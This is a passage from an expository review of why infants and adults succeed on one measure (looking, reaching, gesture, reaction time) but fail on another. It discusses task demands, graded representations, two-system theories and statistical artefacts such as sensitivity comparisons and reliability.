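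With both changes, the children answered correctly more often than chance. They failed when the experimenters made the practice less useful, and also when the experimenters kept the practice but left the apple in the scene. The task-demand account predicts this pattern if either demand alone is enough to overload a child of that age. A Munich group that included Tobias Schuwerk repeated the result with 33-month-olds in 2019, and Scott and two colleagues extended it in 2020. Kaltefleiter and her co-authors found that three-year-olds passed a simplified spoken version, which also fits the account.

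However, the correct container is also the last one that held the apple, so a child who interprets "Where will Emma look for her apple?" as "Where was the apple?" will point to the right picture without thinking about Emma's belief. Children's failures without practice don't rule this out, because practice in answering "where" questions would also help a child who interpreted the question this way. A story in which the brother first moved the apple to a third container and then took it away would distinguish the two interpretations. The replications make it likely that two-year-olds can pass this test, but they don't show how the children do it.

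### One network with two outputs

Munakata and her co-authors explain their own results by graded representations, and they built a small neural network to show how these could work. Its 14 input units stand for seven positions at two depths. In a typical event, a barrier moves across the scene, stops after passing in front of a ball, and later moves back. At each step, the network does four things:

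1. It receives the visible scene as a pattern of active input units. A ball behind the barrier activates none of them.
2. It combines this input with a trace of its own previous activity, in a set of 15 internal units.
3. It uses the internal units to predict the next scene.
4. It compares the prediction with what comes next. The difference, or prediction error, adjusts the strength of its connections.

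The prediction error also represents an infant's surprise, with a larger error corresponding to a longer look. At first the network makes no sensible predictions about the ball. Over many rounds of training, in which hidden balls always reappear, it learns to keep some of the internal activity that the ball caused when it was in view. If the ball then doesn't reappear, the error is large.

To represent reaching, the researchers added a second output that reads from the same internal units. It starts learning later than the prediction output and at a tenth of the rate. Partway through training, the network shows the infants' pattern. Its predictions distinguish a hidden ball from no ball. Its reaching output distinguishes a visible ball from no ball but barely responds to a hidden one.

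A calculation with invented numbers shows how a weak representation can produce this gap. Suppose that an infant's representation of a toy has a strength of 1 while the toy is in view, and retains 80% of its strength for each second the toy is hidden. After four seconds, the strength is 0.8⁴, or about 0.4. If looking longer at an impossible event requires a strength of 0.3 and reaching requires 0.6, she will pass the looking test and fail the search test. She will still reach for a visible toy, because the strength is then 1. If experience raises the share retained to 90%, the strength after four seconds will be about 0.66, and she will pass both tests.

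| Share retained each second | Strength after 4 seconds | Strength after 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41 (looks longer, does not reach) | 0.21 (does neither) |
| 90% | 0.66 (looks longer and reaches) | 0.48 (looks longer, does not reach) |

The infant with the better memory now reaches after a four-second delay, though her arms and her planning are no better. After a seven-second delay she still fails. This resembles what Adele Diamond found in the A-not-B test. Infants under seven and a half months made the error after delays of less than two seconds, and the delay needed to produce it grew by about two seconds a month, to more than ten seconds at 12 months.

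Researchers can stop one part of a network from developing, which they can't do with an infant. Munakata and colleagues froze the connections to the reaching output as soon as that output began to respond to hidden balls, and let the rest of the network keep learning. Its reaching became about as good as the intact network's. When they froze the internal representation and let only the reaching output learn, reaching improved less evenly, and the network still had difficulty with longer delays. In the model, then, strengthening the representation is enough to make a network that reaches only for visible balls reach for hidden ones too.

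The simulation does not show that infants develop in this way, because the researchers made the reaching output slow by design and the opposite order could hardly have appeared. They argue that a reach needs a stronger representation because it takes more effort, is more complex, and infants have had less practice at it. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured the difference. Gary Marcus objected that the network would not generalize as infants do. In one simulation it was trained on 30 of 35 possible objects and then did almost as well with the other five. But the barrier came from only one side, and the network would probably fail if it came from the other. The researchers reply that infants have much richer experience, which is true, but they did not show that richer experience would be enough.

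The two accounts are most alike when the ability infants lack is memory. The idea that infants know objects persist but forget whether a particular toy is behind a screen leads to much the same predictions as the idea that their representation of the toy is weak. But on the task-demand account, infants have, in addition to their memory of particular objects, a general principle that objects continue to exist, which they apply to whatever they remember. Munakata and her co-authors see no need for this principle, and compare infants to planets, which move in accordance with Kepler's laws without representing them.

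They concede that an explanation that treats memory, attention or processing capacity as the missing ability could probably be made to fit all the results. Their main objection is that it explains development entirely by something outside the knowledge in question, and usually does not specify how that something changes.

### Damage to a single network

Brain damage can cause a similar gap in adults. People with prosopagnosia have lost the ability to recognize faces, and some of them cannot tell an experimenter whose face they are looking at. Yet they learn to pair faces with the correct names faster than with incorrect ones, so they must have kept some information about whose face it is. These results don't necessarily mean that the brain has one system for conscious recognition, which the damage destroyed, and another for unconscious recognition, which survived.

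In 1993, Martha Farah, Randall O'Reilly and Shaun Vecera argued that damage to a single system is enough to explain the gap between implicit and explicit measures. They trained a network to link faces with names and with facts such as a person's occupation, then removed some of the units that process faces. The damaged network was poor at naming faces, but it relearned the correct names faster than it learned new ones, because the remaining connections still stored part of what it had learned.

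The thresholds from the previous example work here too. If naming a face requires a strength of 0.6 and the damage has left 0.4, the network cannot name the face, but it has only 0.2 to recover. A wrong name starts at zero, so learning it requires the full 0.6. The explicit test shows whether the representation is above the threshold, while the relearning test reflects how far below it is. Like the infant network, this one shows that a single system could produce the gap, but not that the brain works this way. That possibility still means that a gap between two measures is not enough to infer two separate systems.

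### Toddlers who fail after infants succeed

Both accounts were first developed to explain infants, who begin to search at about eight months. Two-year-olds, who search eagerly but choose the wrong door or cup, are harder to explain.

Poor means-end skill cannot be the reason, because these toddlers can open a door to get a toy. Inhibitory control is a better candidate, given the correlation Price found. But in the door task, as in the towel and button experiments, seeing the toy helped most. So the toddlers seem to have lost track of the ball, not just failed to act on what they knew.

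The simplest version of the graded account does no better. One-year-olds can find a toy under a cloth, so their representation of it must already be strong enough to guide a reach, and another year of experience should make it stronger. Explaining the toddlers' results therefore requires assuming that a representation's strength depends on the situation as well as on the child's age.

Spelke and von Hofsten suggest that children's representations of objects become more precise as they develop. In their account, infants and adults alike represent an object more precisely when they can see it, and less precisely when other objects compete for their attention. Reaching for an object requires knowing exactly where it is, while a rough idea is enough to notice that it has vanished. In the door task, a child could therefore be puzzled by an empty doorway next to the wall without knowing the ball's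 position well enough to choose among four doors. This would also explain why children do much better when they can see a pompom on top of the toy.

The shelf experiment fits less well. Choosing between an upper and a lower cup takes little precision, and most two-year-olds still chose wrongly. Their memory of the ball landing on the floor may have competed with their representation of it on the shelf. If the memory had a strength of 0.5 and the representation a strength of 0.4, they would search below the shelf. But children also did badly when they had seen no earlier landings, so they more likely failed to work out what the shelf would do. In that case, they had no representation of the ball in the right place, not even a weak one.

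### Measuring strength without waiting for failure

The graded account can be circular, as the appeal to performance can. If the only evidence that an infant's representation is weak is that she did not reach, then its weakness does not explain why she didn't.

Researchers can measure the strength of a representation in a network. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, list the number of units that contribute to the representation, how active they are and the noise in the pattern as aspects of strength. In the 1997 network, the researchers compared the internal activity for a hidden ball with that for a visible one by multiplying the corresponding values and adding up the results. The total rose with training and fell the longer the ball was hidden, and they could calculate it without looking at the reaching output.

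With infants, the next best approach is to change something that should affect the strength of a representation and predict the result beforehand. In *Familiarity Breeds Searching*, Shinskey and Munakata let each of 24 seven-month-olds reach repeatedly for one clay object until she lost interest. The researchers then offered her either that object or a new one, sometimes in the light and sometimes just before turning off the light. Infants normally prefer new objects. But if repeated experience strengthens a representation, their representation of the familiar object should be stronger, and they should be more likely to reach for it in the dark.

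| | Familiar object | New object |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 39% of trials | 88% of trials |
| Hidden by darkness | 32% of trials | 20% of trials |

The preference reversed in the dark, as predicted. Thirteen infants reached more for the familiar object and three reached more for new ones. Of the other eight, seven never reached. This is the best evidence that "weak" can mean more than "failed", because the researchers decided which representation should be weaker before they saw any reaching in the dark. A general dislike of reaching in the dark cannot explain the reversal, since it would have affected reaching for both familiar and new objects. But the difference is modest, and the researchers ran no trials in the dark without an object to measure how often infants reach when no object is there.

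It also does not show which of the two accounts is right. Shinskey and Munakata acknowledge that infants might have a full concept of object permanence but remember new objects less well. To help decide, researchers would need to vary familiarity and delay for the same object in both a looking test and a search test. If one representation guides both responses, strengthening it should improve both, or at least not improve one while making the other worse.

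If there is a single representation with fixed thresholds, an infant should also never pass only the test with the higher threshold, except by chance. If looking requires 0.3 and reaching 0.6, she may pass both tests, fail both, or pass only the looking test. But the order of success reversed between two false-belief studies. The children Clements and Perner tested did better with their looks than with their answers, while the four-year-olds tested by Kaltefleiter and her co-authors did better with their answers. A defender of the account could reply that the eye-movement test in the later study was harder and so had a higher threshold. That may be true, but if each test's threshold can be set after the results are in, the account can fit any order of success.

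Munakata and colleagues simulated looking and reaching with a shared representation, but wrote that they had no reason to prefer this to an account with a separate representation for each. They chose the shared one partly because it is harder to see how a single representation could produce the gap.

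## Explaining the gaps by separate kinds of knowledge

Munakata and her co-authors left open the possibility that an infant has one representation of a hidden toy for looking and another for reaching. Several theories go further, holding that the two responses draw on different kinds of knowledge. A child could then have full-strength knowledge of the kind the looking test requires and still lack the kind the search test requires. The theories disagree about what is separate, so different results would support or undermine each one.

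### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey think that infants have a few specialized systems, called core knowledge, for dealing with objects, people and number. *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?* (Woo, Chisholm and Spelke, 2024) describes core knowledge as based in perception, automatic, unconscious and limited in characteristic ways. It is separate from the beliefs that a person can report, revise and use to make plans. A toddler could therefore look longer at a ball that seems to have passed through a shelf, because her core system for objects has detected the mismatch, and still have no belief about shelves that she could use to decide where to search.

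Spelke's theory of objects consists of a few principles, which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill sets out in his lecture notes, *Origins of Mind*. One, cohesion, is that two surface points lie on the same object only if a path of connected surface joins them. Another, rigidity, is that infants take objects to keep their shape as they move, if the scene allows it. Butterfill accepts that these principles describe how infants respond, but argues that infants do not know them in the ordinary sense. If infants did, they could use the principles in any action they are able to perform, but infants who will move a transparent screen to get a toy do much worse when the screen is opaque.

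This argument sets too high a standard for knowledge, since an infant might know that objects persist and yet remember a particular toy too weakly to search for it. The argument is evidence against full, usable knowledge of the hidden toy, but it isn't evidence for core knowledge over a weak representation.

Butterfill has better evidence from adult animals. Chimpanzees look longer at objects with impossible support but fail to use support relations to solve problems, and researchers have found similar gaps in adult tamarins and marmosets. Adult monkeys have no trouble reaching, so immaturity can't be the reason. But from the first trial, dogs looking for a treat searched the near side when there was a barrier and the far side when there wasn't. Either dogs have some further knowledge of barriers that toddlers and monkeys lack, or core knowledge can guide a search.

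Butterfill himself is not satisfied with describing core knowledge as "like knowledge" except that it does not guide action. He compares this to a bag that feels as if it were full of rocks, though its owner is too weak to lift that many rocks. One could say that the bag holds "wrocks", which are just like rocks but have no mass. To explain the gap, theorists have to specify, before the results are in, what core knowledge is and which responses it can guide.

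### Signature limits

Research on number comes closest to meeting that demand. Apperly and Butterfill (2009), in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, describe an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched someone put objects in a box. The infants tended to search twice if they had seen two objects go in, and three times if they had seen three. After seeing four, they tended to search only once. Six-month-olds can tell larger sets apart, such as 8 dots from 16, but they need a ratio of about one to two. Adults who cannot count the items also make exact judgements only up to three or four. Their estimates of larger sets depend on the ratio too, though adults can distinguish finer ratios than infants.

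Apperly and Butterfill call such errors signature limits, meaning errors that a limited system should make and a full one should not. Someone who understands counting has no reason to fail at four objects, so doing so suggests that the response came from the limited system, whether the subject is an infant, a monkey or a hurried adult.

Apperly and Butterfill propose that something similar is true of beliefs. Reasoning about beliefs is slow, because what a person will do depends on her other beliefs and her desires, and almost anything might be relevant. Yet people seem to follow each other's thoughts fast enough to hold a conversation or play football. Apperly and Butterfill conclude that humans have two systems. One is fast, needs little memory or language, and works in much the same way in infants and adults. The other develops later, is slow, and can deal with any belief that the reasoner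 could hold.

The fast system could manage without any concept of belief by tracking something called registration. An agent encounters an object when it is within a certain region around her and nothing hides it. She registers the object at a place if she encountered it there and has not since encountered it anywhere else. The system then predicts that when she wants the object, she will go where she registers it. In the marble story, Sally registers the marble in the basket, so the system correctly predicts that she will go there.

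Registration connects a person, an object and a place, and leaves out how the person thinks of the object. If Lois Lane registers Superman in the sky, she also registers Clark Kent there, because they are the same person. But she does not believe that Clark Kent is in the sky. A system that tracks registration should therefore make errors whenever someone mistakes one object for another.

Apperly and Butterfill also cite evidence that adults work out what other people see even when they don't need to. Dana Samson and her colleagues asked adults how many objects they themselves could see in a scene that included a computer-drawn figure. The adults answered more slowly when the figure could see fewer objects than they could, even in a block of 52 trials in which nobody asked them about its view. But in 2014 Idalmis Santiesteban and her colleagues found a similar delay with an arrow in place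 of the figure, so the figure may simply have drawn people's attention to one side.

### A toy with two colors

In *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, Low and Watts (2013) looked for the error about identity. They first showed participants an actor who always reached for blue things, such as a blue boat rather than a red one. They then introduced a toy dog that was blue on one side and red on the other. In one version of the test, the dog moved from the left box to the right box with its blue side towards the actor. There, in a part of the box that only the participants could see, it turned around several times before returning to the left box with its red side towards the actor.

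The actor has seen a blue toy go into the right box and a red one come out, so he should think the blue one is still there. Participants who understand this will expect him to reach into the right box, which is empty, while those who track only registration will expect him to reach into the left box, because that is where he last encountered the toy. Low and Watts recorded where participants looked in the 1.75 seconds after a signal that the actor was about to reach, and then asked them which box he would look in. The same participants also took a location test based on Southgate and her colleagues' two-door test.

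| Group | Location: correct first look | Location: correct answer | Identity: correct first look | Identity: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 three-year-olds | 94% | 31% | 6% | 13% |
| 16 four-year-olds | 100% | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| 20 adults | 90% | 100% | 25% | 95% |

In the identity test, all three groups looked mostly at the wrong box, although nearly all the adults then gave the right answer. (The paper prints p > 0.05 for the comparison of these looks with chance, which must be a mistake, because random looking would give at most one correct look out of 16 only about once in 3,900 experiments.) The adults' results are the most important because adults have mature inhibitory control and could answer the question. Low and Watts therefore argue that a system that does not represent how the actor sees the toy must have guided the adults' eyes.

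The adults may instead have had one system and too little time. Pierre Jacob points out in *Do we use different tools to mindread a defendant and a goalkeeper?* that only the participants knew there was a single toy. To look at the right box, they had to work out which color the actor saw on each trip and realize that he thought there were two toys, all within 1.75 seconds. They had longer to think before they answered. If their first looks became correct when the actor waited five seconds before reaching, the limit would be the system's speed rather than what it can represent.

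Low and Watts also dismiss learned rules about behavior too quickly. They consider the rule that the actor will reach for whatever is blue, and note that it doesn't explain the spoken answers. But Perner and Ruffman's rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, predicts the looks in both tests, because the actor last saw the toy going into the left box. This rule explains the looks in almost the same way as registration does. The experiment also had no version in which the actor knew that the toy had two colors, so it is hard to rule out that participants looked left just because they had watched the toy go there a moment earlier.

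The location results are surprisingly good. All participants looked at the correct side by the last practice trial, and 90% of adults then passed, whereas many adults in the Munich replication failed the same kind of test. Kulke et al. (2018) tried to replicate four anticipatory-looking tasks and reliably reproduced only one, and that result also disappeared once they removed confounds. The contrast between the two tests holds only if the results of both are reliable.

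Other tests of identity have produced mixed results. Woo and her co-authors cite several studies in which young children failed nonverbal tests about what someone takes an object to be, and several others in which toddlers passed. In one that they passed, 18-month-olds seemed to understand that a woman would mistake a two-piece toy penguin for a one-piece penguin. Low and Watts object that both penguins were present throughout, so the infants could have reasoned about which kinds of toy were there without considering how the woman saw them.

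### Whether someone sees a picture, and how it looks to her

The toddler experiments by Woo and colleagues avoid anticipatory looking. In them, 14- and 15-month-olds watched an actor who sat opposite them, with two pictures of faces on the floor in between. One face was upright for the actor and upside down for the toddler, and the other was the reverse. The actor repeatedly chose the same face, for example the one that was upright for him. He then moved to the toddler's side of the room and turned around, so that both saw the pictures from the same direction, and reached for one of the faces.

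If the toddlers had understood that he liked upright faces, they should have looked longer when he now chose an upside-down one. Instead, the 20 toddlers in the first experiment looked longer when his choice was consistent from his own point of view (18.8 seconds) than when it was not (16.1 seconds). They seemed to think he wanted what they themselves had seen him choose, an upside-down face.

In the second experiment, screens hid one picture from the actor and the other from the toddler. The actor consistently pointed either to the picture he could see or to the one he couldn't. This time, the 32 toddlers looked longer when his choice became inconsistent from his point of view (21.2 seconds against 16.9). So toddlers could follow his move across the room and allow for what he could see, and they failed only when they had to consider how a picture looked to him.

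Here the dissociation is between two kinds of content on a single measure. The toddlers watched similar events of similar length and responded in the same way, so many task demands, such as reaching, speaking or following the story, cannot explain the difference. The experimenters also tried to make the face test easier. In one version, the actor sat at the side, so that neither face was upright for the toddlers, and they looked equally at both outcomes. In another, a live actor stayed where he was and the toddlers moved. These 30 toddlers again looked longer at the choice that was consistent for him. This result also rules out the idea that toddlers had noted which way the faces pointed in the room, because that direction had not changed for the faces he consistently chose.

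When the experimenters showed similar videos to four- and five-year-olds and asked them what the actor would choose, the children took his view into account on 67% of the trials with faces. In a version with a drawing that looks like a duck from one direction and a rabbit from another, 28 of 34 children predicted correctly. These children were older and took a different test, so either difference could explain the improvement.

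The results fit Apperly and Butterfill's theory, but they also fit a single system that learns to handle visibility before it learns to handle appearance. Working out how a face looks from the other side of the room is harder than working out whether a screen is in the way, and children usually learn easier things first. Unlike the single-system explanation, the theory predicts that the fast system will never learn to handle appearance. Testing this prediction requires older participants, because a toddler who fails may just not have learned yet.

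### Knowledge that becomes reportable

Annette Karmiloff-Smith put the separation inside the history of a single piece of knowledge. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), she argued that children first learn to do something well and then store what they have learned again, in formats that more of the mind can use. She distinguished four levels:

- Implicit: the knowledge exists only as part of a procedure, such as a sequence of movements. The child can run the procedure but cannot use its parts for anything else.
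- Explicit 1: the child's mind has stored the knowledge in a more general form, which other processes can use, but she is not aware of it.
- Explicit 2: she is aware of it but cannot put it into words.
- Explicit 3: she can put it into words.

The older format remains when a new one develops, so a child may have the same knowledge in several forms. On this theory, a child who acts correctly but cannot explain why is on her way to being able to explain it, whereas Apperly and Butterfill's fast system does not change.

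Karmiloff-Smith's best-known evidence is a task in which children balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks have a hidden weight at one end. Four-year-olds balance them by feel, shifting each block until it stays up. Six-year-olds place every block at its midpoint, and when a weighted one falls off, they say it can't balance. Eight-year-olds can balance both kinds. Judged by success alone, children seem to know less at six than at four. Karmiloff-Smith took the errors to show that the six-year-olds had formed a theory, that things balance in the middle, and were trusting it over what they could feel. This explains the errors well, but the levels are difficult to test individually. By definition, a child can't report knowledge at the Explicit 1 level, and Karmiloff-Smith did not separate the next two levels in her own experiments.

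Children's gestures can reveal more directly what they know but don't yet say. In 1986, Breckinridge Church and Susan Goldin-Meadow studied children aged five to eight who were explaining their answers to Piaget's conservation problems. In one, the experimenter pours water from a tall, thin glass into a short, wide dish and asks whether the amount is still the same. A child might say that the amount is different because the glass is tall and the dish is short, but use her hands to show that the dish is wider. She has noticed the width, which compensates for the lost height, without mentioning it.

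Church and Goldin-Meadow counted how often each child's gestures and speech conveyed different information, then gave the children some training in conservation. Children with frequent mismatches improved more than those whose gestures and speech usually matched. Michelle Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow found a similar pattern in 1988 with nine- and ten-year-olds learning to solve problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. Random hand movements would not predict who learns, so mismatches are not just careless gesturing.

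The finding supports Karmiloff-Smith's general picture, but it does not require two stores of knowledge. A child could have several ideas about the problem in one system and express the strongest in words and a weaker one in gesture. An experiment by Philip Garber, Martha Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998) points in that direction. Children who rated different solutions to addition problems gave higher ratings to solutions they had expressed only in gesture than to solutions they had not expressed at all. A rating is a judgement, so the ideas in their gestures were already affecting an explicit measure.

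### Which parts of a fact a person represents

Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner (1999) gave a more exact account of implicit knowledge. Suppose a child knows that the duck is in the left box. A full statement of her knowledge would be "I know that it is a fact that the duck is in the left box." They divide such a statement into parts: a property (being in the left box), an individual that has the property (the duck), the fact that this is really so, the attitude (knowing, as opposed to wishing or guessing) and the person who has the attitude. Her knowledge of a part is explicit if something in her mind has the function of representing that part, and implicit if nothing does but the part must still hold for the knowledge to work as it does.

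Different responses require different parts of a representation. The child may need to represent only the left box to look left. To answer "Where is the duck?", she has to connect the place with the duck and treat the connection as a fact. To say that she knows this and isn't guessing, she must also represent her own attitude toward that fact. So on Dienes and Perner's account, a child who looks at the correct box but answers wrongly might have a single representation with some parts missing, rather than two systems.

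They apply the analysis to experiments in which adults memorize strings of letters that follow complicated rules, which the experimenter mentions only afterwards. The adults then judge whether new strings follow the same rules and say how confident they are. They often do better than chance even when they say they are guessing, which suggests that they know something without representing that they know it. But people differ in what they call a guess. Someone with a slight hunch may call it a guess out of caution, in which case she does represent her attitude, just not as certainty.

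### Drawing a path and catching a ball

Adults also show gaps between measures when they think about moving objects, and immature motor skills or poor language can't explain these gaps. In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed university students drawings of curved tubes, seen from above, and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The correct path is a straight line. About a third of the students drew the ball continuing to curve for a simple tube, and about half did so for a spiral one.

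In 1985, Mary Kaiser, Dennis Proffitt and Kenneth Anderson found that students who chose among still drawings of the ball's path often picked a curved one, but when they watched animations, they judged the straight path the most natural. Like the children who thought a straight fall from a cliff looked sillier than a curve, they recognized a correct motion that they could not reliably predict. Both responses were judgements, so the gap is not between implicit and explicit measures. Animation does not always help, however. Proffitt, Kaiser and Susan Whelan reported in 1990 that people misjudge how wheels roll and spin, and that seeing the wheels move did little to correct them.

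Horst Krist, Edgar Fieberg and Friedrich Wilkening (1993) compared judgements with actions. Their participants were children of five to six and nine to ten, and adults. A ball had to leave a raised platform horizontally and land on a target on the floor. If the platform has height *h* and the target is at a horizontal distance *d*, the ball falls for a time √(2*h*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and so it needs a speed of

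v = d √(g / 2h).

A ball pushed off a platform half a meter high must travel at 3.1 meters per second to hit a target one meter away. From a height of one meter, it needs only 2.2 meters per second because it spends longer in the air. When participants pushed the ball themselves, even the youngest pushed harder for more distant targets and more gently from higher platforms. When they judged the right speed on a scale, many of the children ignored the height or thought that a higher platform required a faster ball.

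However, actions do not always show better understanding than judgements. In 1983, McCloskey described an experiment in which students walked across a room and tried to drop a ball onto a target without stopping. The ball keeps moving forward as it falls, so they should have let go before reaching the target. About half of them released it directly above the target, as they would if they thought it would fall straight down. Students who have time to plan an action may base it on the same mistaken belief that they would express in words.

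Kevin Smith, Peter Battaglia and Edward Vul (2018) used the same physical event for several tasks, which makes their comparison more convincing. A ball swings on a string, and someone cuts the string. People's drawings of the ball's path were often wrong, and the errors varied from person to person. But when people had to place a bucket to catch the ball, or cut the string so that the ball would hit a target, their choices fitted accurate physics combined with some uncertainty about the ball's position and speed. Smith and his co-authors conclude that the tasks call on different systems of knowledge. However, the tasks also differ in what people have to work out, since a drawing has to show the whole path and catching requires only the landing point.

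### What a single system cannot explain

The step from a dissociation to two systems needs a prediction from the rival view. Suppose that there is one representation, with strength *s*, and that success on each measure rises as *s* rises:

looking = f(s), answering = g(s).

The two functions can have any shape as long as neither falls as *s* rises. One measure may be easy and the other hard, and the curves may cross, so that people do better at looking than at answering when *s* is high and better at answering than at looking when it is low. But if one situation produces better looking than another, its *s* must be higher, so it cannot also produce worse answering. A single representation of this kind therefore cannot explain such a reversal. Donald Bamber set out this reasoning in 1979, and John Dunn and Kim Kirsner applied it to dissociations in 1988.

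A single representation that is weaker for identity than for location can fit Low and Watts's whole table, provided that the functions change with age. Within each age group, participants did better on the location test than on the identity test, both in their looks and in their answers. A reversal appears when the comparison mixes ages. Three-year-olds in the location test looked correctly far more often than adults in the identity test (94% against 25%), but answered correctly far less often (31% against 95%). Adults are better at answering questions of every kind, so *g* is not the same for them as for three-year-olds. The four-year-olds answered better than they looked in one test and looked better than they answered in the other, but two curves that cross would also produce this.

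The children's responses in the projectile experiment are harder to explain by a single estimate of the speed the ball needed. If the children had used the same estimate to push and to judge, those who pushed more gently from a higher platform should also have judged that the ball needed less speed. Those who judged that it needed more speed must have based that judgement on something else. They may have noticed that the higher platform was farther from the target in a straight line and reasoned that a ball needs more speed to cover a greater distance.

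This is good evidence that the children used different information for the two tasks, but "two systems" usually means more than that. A child with one general ability to learn and reason could have picked up both a feel for pushing balls and a rule of thumb about distance. To show a separate system, researchers need to find the same specific limit at different ages and in different tasks, and show that it persists despite learning elsewhere. The limits on number come close, because adults who have learned arithmetic still show them when they can't count. For beliefs, the corresponding evidence would be that adults keep looking at the wrong box even when they have plenty of time, and that knowing the actor thinks there are two toys reduces those looks only when they are answering a question.

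## When a gap between two measures is a statistical artefact

Task demands, weak representations and separate systems are needed as explanations only if the gap between the two measures is real. Often the evidence is that a group did significantly better than chance on one measure but not on the other. This is weaker than it seems, because the two results usually come from different calculations.

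In 2014, Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues reported that people detect liars better unconsciously than consciously. Participants watched videos of suspects, some of whom were lying. When asked who had lied, they were right 49.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. In another task, a suspect's picture flashed up too briefly to see clearly, and participants then sorted a word such as "deceitful" or "honest" as fast as they could. They were faster when the picture matched the word, such as when a liar's picture came before a word about lying. This effect was statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the reaction times were a better guide to who had lied than the participants' answers. In 2015, Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg used the reaction time on each trial to guess whether the suspect had lied. Their guesses were right 50.6% of the time, which was not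 significantly better than the participants' own answers.

### A clear effect and a poor guess

Suppose an experimenter times 100 looks at an impossible event and 100 at a possible one, and the looks at the impossible event are longer by 0.4 standard deviations on average. The usual test divides this difference by its standard error:

t = 0.4 / √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 2.8.

If the events made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about one time in 200. Suppose someone learns how long a single look lasted and must guess which event the infant was watching. If looking times follow two bell curves of equal width, the best rule is to guess "impossible" whenever the look is longer than the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is 0.2 standard deviations from each average, so the guess is right with probability Φ(0.2) ≈ 0.58, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below the point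 *x* standard deviations above its mean. With 1,000 looks at each event, *t* would rise to about 9, but the guess would still be right only 58% of the time.

The experimenter then asks 100 children a direct question with two possible answers, and 58 answer correctly, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.13). By the usual reasoning, the looks show knowledge that the answers do not, even though a single look and a single answer are equally informative.

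Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, make the same point with newborn babies. Boys weigh slightly more than girls on average. The difference is obvious in a sample of 3,000 of each, but guessing a baby's sex from its weight is correct only about 55% of the time.

The average violation-of-expectation effect in the meta-analysis by Kunin and her co-authors was 0.29 standard deviations. By the same calculation, someone using a single look to guess whether the infant saw an expected or unexpected event would be right 56% of the time. A group average can show an effect even if each look contains little information, so this result is compatible with their conclusion that infants respond to unexpected events. But a significant looking-time effect is not enough to show that looks contain more information than searches or answers.

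### Putting both measures on one scale

Researchers can compare two measures by expressing each as a sensitivity, d′, the distance between two averages in standard deviations. If people answer a two-choice question without favoring either answer, d′ = 2Φ⁻¹(proportion correct), so 58% correct gives a d′ of 0.4. For reaction times, Meyen and colleagues find each participant's median and treat every faster response as a guess that the hidden picture matched the word, and every slower one as a guess that it did not. They calculate d′ from the accuracy of these guesses and test whether it differs from the d′ for the direct question.

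Meyen and colleagues applied this method to a well-known experiment that Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues published in 1998. In the original, participants decided whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before it, another number appeared for 43 milliseconds between strings of letters that masked it. Participants responded 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of five, although they could barely detect the masked numbers in direct tests. Meyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 people and 256 trials per task, and asked them directly whether the masked number was larger or smaller than five.

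| Measure | Usual result | Correct guesses | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | significantly above chance | 54.9% | 0.26 |
| Reaction time | 12 ms faster when the numbers match | 54.9% | 0.25 |

Reaction times were therefore no more informative than answers. The direct result was no longer significant when the researchers kept only seven participants with 112 trials each, as in one of the original direct tests. The original study had nearly eight times as many trials for reaction times as for that test, so it was much more likely to find an effect in the reaction times.

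Meyen and colleagues then used published statistics to estimate both sensitivities for 15 influential studies, which had claimed an advantage for the indirect measure in 44 comparisons. They confirmed the advantage in eight, found no significant difference in 35, and found a significant advantage for the direct measure in one. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Streicher, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 16 brain-imaging studies and found evidence of an advantage for the indirect measure in eight of 80 conditions. When in doubt, both teams made choices that favored the indirect measure.

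These reanalyses leave most of the original claims unproven, but they do not show that the two measures are equally sensitive in all those cases. Meyen and colleagues calculate that Dehaene's original study had only a 46% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 in d′. *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming* applies the method to an experiment with masked words, where d′ was 0.087 for reaction times and 0.031 for direct answers. The first is almost three times the second, but with 16 participants the difference was far from significant.

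Some researchers create a gap by excluding participants who do well on the direct test, aiming to keep only those who saw nothing. Suppose everyone's true accuracy is 55% and each person answers 100 questions. About half will score above 55% by luck. If the researcher excludes them, the rest will average about 51%, although they see just as much as the people excluded. Their reaction times will still reflect their true sensitivity, and so will seem to contain more information than their answers.

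*Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-designed experiment that did find an advantage for reaction times over direct answers. Six people each completed at least 3,360 trials of each task. An arrow flashed for 12.5 milliseconds, then a second arrow masked it. The participants first practiced identifying the hidden arrow with a longer gap between the arrows, so poor scores were unlikely to mean that they had misunderstood the task. In three of the six, reaction times were more sensitive to the hidden arrow's direction than direct answers were, but only when the second arrow followed very soon after the first. The effect seems real in some people under narrow conditions, a more modest claim than the early studies made.

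### Unreliable scores hide agreement

Poor measurement can also make two tests of the same ability look unrelated. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people. The rest comes from things such as a noise in the corridor or a missed nap. If the errors on two tests are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

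Suppose a looking test has a reliability of 0.3, a spoken test has a reliability of 0.8, and the abilities they measure have a true correlation of 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.24 ≈ 0.29. A researcher would need about 90 children to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 20 if both tests were perfectly reliable. A study of 24 children, a common size in this field, would miss the correlation about seven times out of ten.

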